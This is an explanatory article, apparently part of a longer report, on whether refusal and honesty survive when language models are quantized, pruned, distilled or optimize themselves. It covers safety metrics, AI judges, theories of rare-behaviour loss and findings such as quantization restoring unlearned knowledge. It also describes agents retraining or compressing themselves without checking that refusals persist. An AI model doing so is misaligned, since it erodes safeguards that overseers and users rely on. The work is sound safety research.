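# Do safety behaviors survive when AI systems compress and optimize themselves?

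## Compression, fine-tuning and the safety behaviors at stake

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to decline dangerous requests and answer truthfully, then tests whether it does. Large models are expensive to run, so the developer or somebody else often produces a smaller or faster version afterwards, and many people end up using that version. The tests were done on the original, so their results may not hold for the new version. AI systems now do part of this work on themselves, so the same concern applies to changes that no engineer made by hand.

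Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a typical example of a model whose weights, the eight billion numbers that determine what it writes, are free for anyone to download. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, converted the original file of about 15 gigabytes into thirteen smaller ones, several less than a third of its size, using llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. According to Kurt, most uses of llama.cpp rely on reduced files like these. Often someone other than the developer makes them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how altered models drift from their originals, lists its download sources for reduced versions of seven models, and six are third-party uploads.

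*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only about 4 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, to quantized copies (models compressed by storing them at lower numerical precision). But downloads are a rough guide to use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that a large deployment can count as a single download, and that re-uploads for local use cluster around small, popular models.

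### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model can continue any document but doesn't reliably follow instructions, let alone decline them. Post-training then teaches it to do both. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning it is rewarded for answers that pass some check. The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 through them in the order above, and Apertus 1.5 through reinforcement learning before preference optimization. Fine-tuning in general means further training an already trained model on a narrower set of data, and anyone who has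 the weights can do it.

Few developers publish enough to show how much of a model's training concerns safety, but the Allen Institute for AI released the complete training data of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase and about 45 billion in supervised fine-tuning, less than a hundredth as many. Pretraining took 47 days and post-training took nine. Of the 2,253,916 fine-tuning examples, 86,224 were safety examples, or 3.8 percent. The preference stage drew 11,881 of its 200,000 prompts from safety data, and the reinforcement-learning set had no safety category. If the safety examples in fine-tuning were of average length, they made up about three in every ten thousand tokens of the model's training. Post-training was also a small share of the total for SmolLM3,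 another open model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it.

Some of Olmo 3's safety data has little to do with danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that CoCoNot, one of the model's three safety sources, also contains incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and requests that treat the model as a human being. The right response to many of these is to admit a limit, which is closer to honesty than to harm prevention. Olmo 3's data tables have no separate category for honesty, so whatever the model learns about it comes from these examples and from good answers in general.

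Developers currently tend to teach safety late in training and with little data, but they do not have to. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, studies the effects of including text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI in pretraining data.

### Quantization, pruning and distillation

Compression means making a trained model cheaper to store or run, and it comes in three main forms.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits than the 16 normally used for each. Eight bits allow 256 distinct values, 4 bits allow 16, 3 bits allow 8, and 2 bits allow 4. In a simple 4-bit scheme that Kurt describes, the program divides the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scale *s* for each block, and replaces every weight with a whole number *q* between −8 and 7. When the model runs, it uses *s* × *q* in place of the original weight. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.053 is 2.65 steps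 from zero, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.06. Nearly every weight in the block shifts a little. Each bit removed doubles the spacing between allowed values, which roughly quadruples the variance of the error, while the additional reduction in file size gets smaller. Kurt's 8-bit file was 47 percent smaller than the original, the 4-bit files about 70 percent smaller, and the 3-bit files about 75 percent smaller.

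Three names come up constantly:

- GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those still to come, to make up for the error so far.
- AWQ protects the weights that act on the largest activations (the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it runs) by rescaling them before rounding.
- GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, which holds weights at anything from 2 to 16 bits.

Some methods also quantize the activations. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Most of these methods quantize a finished model, which engineers call "post-training quantization". The name is confusing because it is unrelated to post-training in the sense above. The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) describes the alternative, quantization-aware training, which lets the model adapt to the rounding during training.

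Pruning removes parts of the model. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero where they seem to matter least. The grids of weights keep their shape, and *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) says that even specialized software gets no relevant gain in speed or memory from the zeros. Structured pruning makes the model smaller by removing whole units, such as a layer or an attention head (a component that relates words to one another). A compromise between the two is to zero exactly two weights in every group of four, a pattern that some chips can exploit.

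Many pruning and quantization methods decide which weights matter by running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) stress that this data determines which weights the method preserves. The two pruning methods they test use ordinary web text by default.

Pruning damages a model, so most recipes retrain it afterward. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls this retraining by its common name, healing. According to *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026), healing is generally done by fine-tuning or distillation. It is short compared with pretraining but can still be extensive. *Small LLMs* (2026) retrained pruned models on 50 billion tokens, slightly more than Olmo 3 used in all its supervised fine-tuning. A healed model has therefore been both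 pruned and retrained, and whoever chose the retraining data decided whether it contained any refusals.

Distillation trains a student model, usually smaller, to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student may copy the teacher's answers, or it may match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the answers alone. Von Rad and colleagues describe a common pipeline that prunes the teacher to get a compact student and then trains that student on the teacher's outputs.

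### Changes that should leave the output alone

Other ways of saving money leave the weights unchanged. Engineers write faster kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. They use caching, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. They also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the full model checks them in one pass.

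Speculative decoding is safe in principle because its rule for accepting proposed tokens reproduces the full model's probabilities exactly, however bad the draft model is. The rule accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, *p*_full / *p*_draft). Suppose that at the start of an answer the full model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.7, while the draft model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The rule then accepts "Sure" half the time it is proposed, so "Sure" appears in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of cases. It always accepts "Sorry", which accounts for 0.4 of cases. When it rejects "Sure", it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the full model did. Here that is only "Sorry", which gains the remaining 0.3 and reaches 0.7.

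Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* that the guarantee holds only for this strict rule. Looser rules accept more proposals and run faster, but they let some of the draft model's preferences into the answer. In the example, more answers would begin with "Sure".

Implementations of speculative decoding can also have bugs. Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, examined programs that apply the technique to many requests at once. Several widely used ones produced repeated words or placeholder symbols while reporting competitive speeds. The programs lost track of each token's position and cached result because requests in the same batch accept different numbers of drafted tokens. Kaplan's control runs exposed two implementation bugs that would otherwise have been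 mistaken for a loss of quality.

Even correct code leaves some variation in a model's output. Computers round as they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and in fast kernels that order depends on how many requests are processed together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore produce different text alone and in a batch, even at temperature zero, where a model always takes its top-scoring token. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) measured shifts of up to about 0.1 in the raw scores, enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. If those two are "Sure" and "Sorry", the swap may change the whole answer. The reference model, the fully tested version against which an optimized one is compared, can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a small gap between the two versions means little until somebody has measured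 this background variation.

### Refusal rate, over-refusal and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest, a common test set, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a model to produce the harmful content. Many of these requests use a jailbreak, which is a role-play or other trick meant to get around the model's training.

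A model can fail to refuse a harmful request and still produce nothing harmful, because its answer is garbled, evasive or wrong. The attack success rate is therefore not always the complement of the refusal rate, though Ettinger and colleagues treat it that way on several tests. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) instead counts the answers that an AI judge labels unsafe or controversial. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports refusals of unsafe prompts, refusals of safe prompts and harmful answers separately, which is better for compressed models because they sometimes write nonsense.

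The following table, with invented numbers, shows why.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 95% | 5% | 4% |
| Copy A | 98% | 60% | 1% |
| Copy B | 80% | 4% | 18% |
| Copy C | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Copy A has largely lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and refuses most requests, so it would rank as the safest of the four by refusal rate alone. Copies B and C have the same refusal rate, but B gives harmful answers where the reference model would have refused, while C mostly produces useless text.

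The 70-billion-parameter model K2-V2 Instruct resembles copy A. In comparisons by Ettinger and colleagues, it refused 99.6 percent of harmful jailbreak prompts but complied with only 5.7 percent of the harmless prompts written in the same style. It still had the highest average across the safety tests in its comparison group.

### AI judges and their errors

A safety test can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so researchers use another AI model to label them. This AI judge may be a general chatbot given written instructions or a smaller model trained for the task, such as WildGuard, which Ettinger and colleagues use for most of their refusal tests. The judge receives the request and the answer, then labels the answer as refusal or compliance, or as safe or unsafe.

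Judges can mislabel an answer that opens with an apology and then supplies the instructions, or one that agrees cheerfully but says nothing useful. Von Rad and colleagues checked two judges against human labels on 200 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the humans 97 percent of the time and a smaller classifier 91 percent. The classifier mislabeled about nine answers in a hundred, so a fall in the refusal rate from 95 to 92 percent is smaller than its error. Using the same judge for both versions of a model cancels some of this error, provided that the judge errs equally often, and in the same direction, on both. Clumsier prose from a compressed model could easily break that condition. Judges can also grade the same answer differently on a second pass. When Kaplan had one grade the same answers twice on a seven-point scale, the two grades matched 86 percent of the time.

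Attack success rates also depend on what the judge is shown. *Beyond Routine Compliance* gives its judge only the final answer, so harmful content in the model's hidden reasoning does not count. Rates from studies with different judges or rules are not directly comparable, even when the studies use the same prompts.

### Self-optimization

Self-optimization is when an AI system changes its own weights, memory, tools or serving code, or those of its successor, to make itself or its successor better or cheaper. The forms differ in how directly they affect the weights. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, may rewrite the kernels and scheduling code that serve it, as OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may also train a better draft model for its speculative decoding. Neither change should affect the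 output, except through the bugs and rounding effects described above.

An agent may also edit its standing instructions, its tools or the notes it keeps between tasks. This leaves the weights unchanged but can change behavior considerably, because a model's answer depends on all the text in its context. An agent may go further and quantize or prune its own weights, or choose the calibration data for doing so. It may write training examples and fine-tune itself on them, or run the post-training of the model that will replace it. The agent is then choosing the data that determine whether refusals survive, and an instruction to cut costs or raise a benchmark score does not by itself require it to check whether they do.

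## Why compression might remove rare behaviors first: the theory

There are three arguments for expecting compression to remove safety behaviors first, although no compression method singles them out. Compression minimizes average error, so it can leave large errors on rare inputs. A model may learn behaviors less strongly from small datasets than from large ones. Rounding may erase small weight changes, and safety training may make only small changes. These arguments rely on different senses of "rare", and refusal is not always rare in those senses.

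### Three senses of "rare"

A behavior is rare in training if few of the training examples call for it. Refusal is usually rare in this sense, as the makeup of Olmo 3's training data showed. A behavior is rare in use if few of the model's requests call for it, which depends on who is using the model. Refusal may hardly ever be needed in a company's internal coding assistant, but it is needed often in a public chatbot that people keep trying to jailbreak. A behavior may also depend on small weight changes, because post-training moved each weight only slightly from its pretrained value.

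| Behavior | Rare in training | Rare in use | Rests on small weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question instead of continuing the text | Yes | No | Usually |
| Refusing, in an internal coding assistant | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Refusing, in a chatbot under constant attack | Yes | No | Usually |
| Recalling an obscure fact from pretraining | Yes | Yes | No |

Post-training teaches chatbots both to follow instructions and to refuse, but they have to follow instructions on nearly every request and refuse only some. If compression damages refusal and leaves instruction-following intact, a likely explanation is that refusal is used less often. If the only cause were that post-training makes small weight changes, both behaviors would be at risk.

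### Averaging

Suppose a model needs some behavior on one input in 10,000, and compression destroys only this behavior. Average accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, for example from 80 to 79.99 percent. This drop would be too small to notice even on a test of 10,000 questions, where the standard error of the score is about 0.4 points, forty times as large.

Many compression methods also work with averages. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim et al., 2025) gives the usual objective of quantization as ‖*WX* − *Q*(*W*)*Q*(*X*)‖², where *X* is the inputs to a layer, *W* is its weights, and *Q* is the rounding. This is the total squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization, measured on the calibration data. Wee and colleagues follow common practice and calibrate on 128 samples of Wikipedia text. This text contains no requests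 that the model should refuse, so the objective gives no weight to preserving refusal.

Results from Wee and colleagues suggest that the quantization objective affects how much of a model's safety training survives. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4-bit weights and activations and measured its accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. A strong existing method lowered the score from 62.6 to 57.5 percent, and average accuracy on eleven general tasks from 68.0 to 65.3. The pretrained model, before any safety training, scores 50.3 on SafetyBench, so quantization removed about two fifths of what fine-tuning had added. When they changed the objective to penalize resemblance to the pretrained model where fine-tuning had altered its predictions most, the safety score rose to 60.1, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The same change gained only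 0.3 points on Qwen2-7B. SafetyBench also does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Averaging explains why losing a rare behavior would add little to the error a compression method measures, but not why compression would damage that behavior. A model's behaviors share weights, so a layer that still computes nearly the same outputs for Wikipedia text will probably do so for harmful requests as well. The argument that rare behaviors go first is stronger for pruning, since a method that deletes the weights with the least effect on the calibration text will delete any weights that matter only for refusal. A later section covers the evidence on whether models have such weights.

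### Rare groups in the training data

A theory of why neural networks memorize gives one reason rare behaviors might be more fragile. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers a classifier that learns from *n* examples drawn from many subpopulations, such as different bird species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some appear only once in the training data. Memorizing that one example helps with later members if the subpopulation's true frequency is around 1/*n*, but is useless if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner can't tell from a single example which case applies, so the most accurate learner memorizes examples of both kinds.

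Feldman defines the memorization of an example as how much including it in training raises the probability that the model labels it correctly. Failing to memorize can lower accuracy. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that does not fit the data well then falls about 7 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy.

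Feldman treats compression as one of several techniques that limit memorization, and admits that this is a simplification. In one calculation, a cap on memorization lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on a problem with 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points on the same problem with 10,000. If a dataset mixes two such groups, the same cap therefore lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. Feldman notes that later experiments by Hooker and colleagues, covered in the next section, confirmed such differences for compressed models.

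Experiments also directly support the underlying account of memorization. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 models on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. About 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. Accuracy on each of 1,298 test images depended strongly on a single memorized training image. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), work on language tasks also supports the theory, though it remains unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets.

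However, fine-tuning data can contain tens of thousands of safety examples, and most harmful requests resemble many others. The theory therefore applies more to unusual cases of refusal, such as a danger that only one or two examples covered, or a request in an uncommon language. It applies equally to harmless requests that look dangerous, like the question about killing a frozen process, because these are also exceptions to a pattern. If compression mainly removes exceptions, over-refusal should rise along with harmful compliance.

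Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, analyze what happens when somebody prunes a model that has already finished training. They bound the increase in loss (the error that training minimizes) for a group *a* of examples:

*R*(*a*) ≤ ‖*g*ₐ‖ × ‖*Δ*‖ + ½ *λ*ₐ × ‖*Δ*‖² + smaller terms

Here *Δ* is the change that pruning makes to the weights. The gradient *g*ₐ measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move, and *λ*ₐ measures how quickly that slope can change. For the same amount of pruning, the loss can rise more for a group with a large gradient or a large *λ*ₐ.

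Small groups tend to have large gradients. At a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of two groups, weighted by size, must cancel, so their lengths are inversely proportional to the sizes of the groups. If 3.8 percent of the examples are refusals (the share of safety examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data), the gradient for refusals is about 25 times as long as the gradient for everything else. This makes the loss on refusals more sensitive to small weight changes, but compression won't necessarily raise it. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so a small weight change that raises the loss on refusals through the gradient lowers the loss on the other examples, and a change with the opposite effect is just as possible. The result also assumes that training has reached a minimum, and fine-tuning of a language model may stop well before one.

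Curvature is more informative. For a model that chooses between two labels, Tran and colleagues show that the bound on curvature grows with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to one of the labels. If the choice is between refusing and complying, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01 for a request the model refuses with probability 0.99, and 0.24 for one it refuses with probability 0.6. The model's decision is therefore much easier to change on requests close to the decision boundary.

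In their main experiment, Tran and colleagues used a network to sort more than 20,000 photographs of faces by ethnicity. White faces made up 42 percent of the data, and a group labeled "Others" made up 7 percent. As they pruned more of the network, accuracy on white faces held steady and even rose, while accuracy on "Others" dropped sharply. The network was already much worse at "Others" before pruning, so the experiment does not separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. The distinction matters for refusal because a model may refuse with high confidence even if refusals are rare in its training data. This analysis suggests that compression should preserve refusals of blatantly harmful requests but damage refusals of borderline ones.

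### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theorem about what happens to safety training when a model changes further. They use the fact that predicting text well and encoding it in few bits are equivalent, so that the number of bits a model needs per unit of text can stand in for its loss. ("Compression" in their title means this encoding of text, not making a model smaller.)

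The theorem concerns three datasets. *D*₁ is large and represents pretraining, *D*₂ is small and represents alignment, and *D*₃, the "perturbation", is an even smaller set of new training data. The ratio *k* is the size of *D*₁ divided by the size of *D*₂. As *D*₃ grows, the model's encoding of *D*₂ changes at a rate proportional to *k* times the rate for *D*₁, so the loss on each dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. For Olmo 3, *k* is about 120 if *D*₂ is all of its supervised fine-tuning data, and more than 3,000 if *D*₂ is only the safety examples.

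The proof depends on several assumptions:

- *D*₁ is much larger than *D*₂, and *D*₃ is much smaller than *D*₂.
- The three datasets have different and independent distributions.
- In each dataset, the probabilities of the possible texts follow a Pareto distribution (a few very high values and many low ones) with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory.
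- The model captures texts perfectly up to some length and not at all beyond it.
- The model learns from all three datasets together, whereas in practice developers train on them one after another.

The direction of the change is also less certain than its size. Ji and colleagues define their measure as a constant minus the number of bits per unit of text, but then treat smaller values as better. Under this definition, fewer bits give a larger value, so larger values should be better. They prove that the measure rises for both datasets, which by their formula would mean that the model gets better at encoding them. Therefore, only their experiments support the claim that alignment suffers.

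In those experiments, the researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but ended up less safe. Safety initially fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the unsafe answers directly opposed the earlier training, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of neutral data.

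The theorem applies even less to lost precision, because its perturbation is additional training data, and neither quantizing nor pruning a model adds any. The theory does assume that a larger model can capture longer texts, but the theorem holds model size fixed. Elasticity is directly relevant to the retraining that often follows compression. Healing a pruned model on general text adds training data, and so does an agent fine-tuning itself on examples of its own work. Even then, the theorem's conditions may not hold, because it requires a perturbation much smaller than the alignment data, and healing sometimes takes as many tokens as a whole round of supervised fine-tuning. A perturbation that large could do more damage than a small one, but the theorem does not cover it.

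### Rounding

The rounding argument, unlike elasticity, is about numerical precision. If fine-tuning changes a weight by less than the distance between the values quantization allows, the old and new weights may round to the same number. Quantization would then return the model to something like its state before fine-tuning.

Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart and fine-tuning raises every weight by 0.001. A weight that goes from 0.0520 to 0.0530 rounds to 0.05 both times, so its change disappears. But one that goes from 0.0545 to 0.0555 rounds to 0.05 before and 0.06 after, so its change grows tenfold. If the weights lie evenly within the rounding intervals, about 90 percent round to the same value as they would have without fine-tuning, and 10 percent shift by a full 0.01. The average shift is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as before rounding.

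A model's computations add up many weights at once, so the average is what counts. Take a sum over 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. Fine-tuning raised this sum by about 4.1. After rounding, the expected increase is still 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(4,096 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.19. Nine tenths of the individual changes have gone, but their joint effect is intact to within about 5 percent. Smaller changes do worse:

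| Change per weight | Share of weights that move | Expected change in the sum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 4.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Rounding the pretrained weights also adds an error of about 0.18 to the sum regardless of what the fine-tuning did, enough to obscure a change of 0.04.

Rounding therefore preserves fine-tuning when many weights push the result in the same direction and are spread evenly within their rounding intervals. It can erase fine-tuning that depends on only a few weights. If ten weights each have a 10 percent chance of moving, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them moves. Rounding error can also exceed the small net effect of changes that mostly cancel one another.

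The worst case is a model that has already been quantized, because its weights start exactly on the allowed values. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.05 to 0.051, rounding to the same allowed values always returns it to 0.05. Any change smaller than half the gap between allowed values is lost, no matter how many weights change. An agent that repeatedly fine-tunes and requantizes itself could therefore lose all its small corrections, unless it keeps a full-precision copy of the weights.

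### The return of unlearned knowledge

The best-known test of the rounding argument concerns unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget specific material, such as copyrighted books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. GPTQ and AWQ were no better than plain rounding at keeping the knowledge from returning.

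Quantization returned the models to their earlier state rather than merely damaging them, and it undid the side effects of unlearning as well as the unlearning itself. One unlearning method had lowered a model's score on related material, which it was supposed to remember, from 66.9 to 33.7. Quantization to 4 bits raised that score to 51.3, almost the same as the original model's 50.5 at 4 bits.

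Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that a weight change must exceed the rounding step to survive. *QUAIL* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, makes the more careful claim that if the change is less than half a step, there is a significant probability that the original and changed weights round to the same value. *QUAIL* concludes that when this happens to a large share of the weights, the two quantized models become indistinguishable. But in the example above, 90 percent of the weights round to the same value, and the remaining 10 percent produce the whole effect.

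Unlearning probably fails because its changes are unusually small and delicate. Zhang and colleagues point out that common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates (which set the size of each training step) of at most 0.00001, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in training Llama3-8B. The unlearning methods also train the model to keep its other answers unchanged, so their effect may depend on fine distinctions between inputs rather than one consistent change. When they used larger learning rates and updated only the most relevant parts of the model, much less of the unlearned material came back. With one method, the 4-bit model's score for reciting the books fell from 75.6 to 16.4.

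Refusal training, like unlearning, suppresses something the pretrained model could produce. Whether refusal is as easy to reverse as unlearning depends on how large and how consistent the weight changes from training are, and developers can influence both.

### Evidence that fine-tuning changes compress well

Other researchers have discarded most of the information in fine-tuning changes and found that the models still worked. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and kept one bit for each difference, recording whether the weight had gone up or down. It then gave all the differences in each grid of weights the same size, which started as their average size and was then adjusted using a small sample of web text.

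Llama 2-7B scores 39.0 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and its fine-tuned chat version scores 45.3. The one-bit version scored 41.1 before the adjustment and 45.0 after it. The adjustment mattered more for the 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning had raised its score from 44.8 to 52.8, but the unadjusted one-bit version scored 41.6, worse than the pretrained model. Adjusting the sizes raised the score to 51.4. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) also reports that small errors in the size can degrade performance. Compression therefore has to preserve the overall strength of the changes as well as their direction.

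Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, went further with a method called DARE, which deletes a random share *p* of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*). With 90 percent deleted, the surviving changes become ten times as large, as in the rounding example. Yu and colleagues prove that this keeps each layer's expected output the same. In their tests, models lost little ability at instruction-following, mathematics or coding when 90 percent of the changes were deleted, and the same was true of the largest models at 99 percent. Without the rescaling, deleting even 30 or 40 percent made the models noticeably worse.

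DARE worked on the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning, which were usually less than 0.002, but failed on those from continued pretraining, which were around 0.03. Small changes were easier to compress than large ones, the opposite of what the rounding argument would suggest.

Both methods leave the pretrained weights unchanged, however, while ordinary quantization rounds all the weights together. In a comparison closer to normal practice, Liu and colleagues quantized the whole Llama 2-7B chat model with GPTQ. At 4 bits it still scored 44.9 on TruthfulQA, though its score on school mathematics fell from 22.7 to 19.5. At 2 bits it scored 43.7 on TruthfulQA, but its mathematics score fell to 10.8, below the pretrained model's. In this case, the TruthfulQA gain from fine-tuning survived compression better than mathematical ability did.

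This is good evidence that rounding does not generally erase fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because neither Liu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested refusal. They measured abilities that a model needs on every test question, so a behavior confined to unusual requests could have disappeared without affecting their scores.

### What experiments should find

The arguments lead to different predictions, which experiments on compressed models can check:

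- If averaging is to blame, refusal can decline while general scores hold steady. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the calibration data should prevent part of the decline.
- If compression hits exceptions and borderline cases hardest, models should go on refusing blatant requests and fail first on unusual or disguised ones. They should also start refusing more harmless requests.
- If elasticity matters, pruning alone should not affect safety more than other abilities. Healing on text without refusals should restore general ability but not refusal, and may reduce refusal further.
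- If rounding erases safety training, 8-bit models should be almost unaffected and 4-bit models clearly worse. Their answers should become more like those of the pretrained model, not just less coherent.
- If safety training is as robust as the changes that BitDelta and DARE compress, refusal at 4 bits should survive about as well as instruction-following.

Rarity may also have no effect on which behaviors compression removes first. If so, refusal and general ability should decline in similar proportion under any compression method.

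## What compressed networks forget: experiments outside safety

Researchers first studied image classifiers for signs that compression removes rare behaviors. The training photographs are labeled, so experimenters can count the examples in each class and see which classes lose accuracy. These experiments, and later ones on language models, show that compression mainly hurts performance on a minority of inputs, which are usually difficult for the original model but not always rare.

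### Thirty networks per setting

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks for each setting. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points disagree about many images, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network would mix the effect of pruning with chance. The researchers pruned networks by gradually removing the weights closest to zero during training, so that the remaining weights could adapt. They quantized networks that had finished training at 32 bits.

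For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, which gave 30 differences per class in each setting. To check whether compression had changed these differences, they used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for the spread in each group. They counted a class as affected if a change at least that large would occur by chance at most 5 percent of the time.

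| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images whose usual label changed (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

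Pruning 90 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only four points, but it shifted the accuracy of 637 of the 1,000 classes relative to the average. Some improved and others got worse, and the average loss was far larger than the average gain. However, about 50 classes would pass a 5 percent significance threshold by chance, so the results for 16-bit storage and 30 percent pruning are close to what would appear with no effect. With 30 networks per setting, the test can also detect very small changes.

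The last column counts what Hooker and colleagues call Pruning Identified Exemplars. These are images whose most common label among the 30 unpruned networks differs from their most common label among the 30 pruned networks. An engineer can find them without knowing the correct labels. But 16-bit storage, which barely alters a network, produced more of them than 30 percent pruning did. Roughly 2,000 images are therefore probably so close to a tie between labels that their most common label changes for almost any reason. Pruning 90 percent of the weights added about 3,000 to that number, and 8-bit quantization added fewer than 200.

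### Difficult images and rare images

The unpruned networks correctly labeled 39.8 percent of the images affected by 90 percent pruning and 81.2 percent of the others. Part of this gap follows from the definition of an affected image, which is one that the pruned and unpruned networks usually label differently. At least one group is usually wrong about such an image, so an image that every network labels correctly can never qualify.

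Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected. The volunteers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of the others. They found several objects, such as a canoe and its paddle, in 59 percent of the affected images and 40 percent of the others. Fine distinctions, such as the one between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, were involved in 44 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of the others. Blur and similar defects were about equally common in both groups.

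The damage is hard to attribute to rarity, because most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training photographs, so class frequency can explain little of the difference in damage between them. A photograph of a canoe and a paddle may also be ordinary and still have two reasonable labels. If the official label is wrong, a network that stops giving it has not lost anything useful.

A model's confidence does not separate the two explanations either. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) used training sets in which 20 percent of the images were unusual and another 20 percent had scrambled labels. By the end of ordinary training, networks gave similarly low probabilities to the labels of both groups. When the researchers added flipped and cropped copies of the images that were hardest for the network, its confidence rose much more for the unusual images than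 for the mislabeled ones. More examples can therefore repair a weakness caused by rarity much better than one caused by a bad label.

Pruning also lowered accuracy on altered photographs, which none of the networks had seen in training. In the 2019 experiments, 90 percent pruning lowered accuracy from 69.5 to 64.1 percent on images with changed brightness, and from 42.2 to 25.3 percent on images covered in random specks, called impulse noise. This agrees with the prediction that compressed models fail first on unusual inputs. Jailbreaks are deliberately unusual inputs, so the prediction applies to them too.

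### Blond men in CelebA

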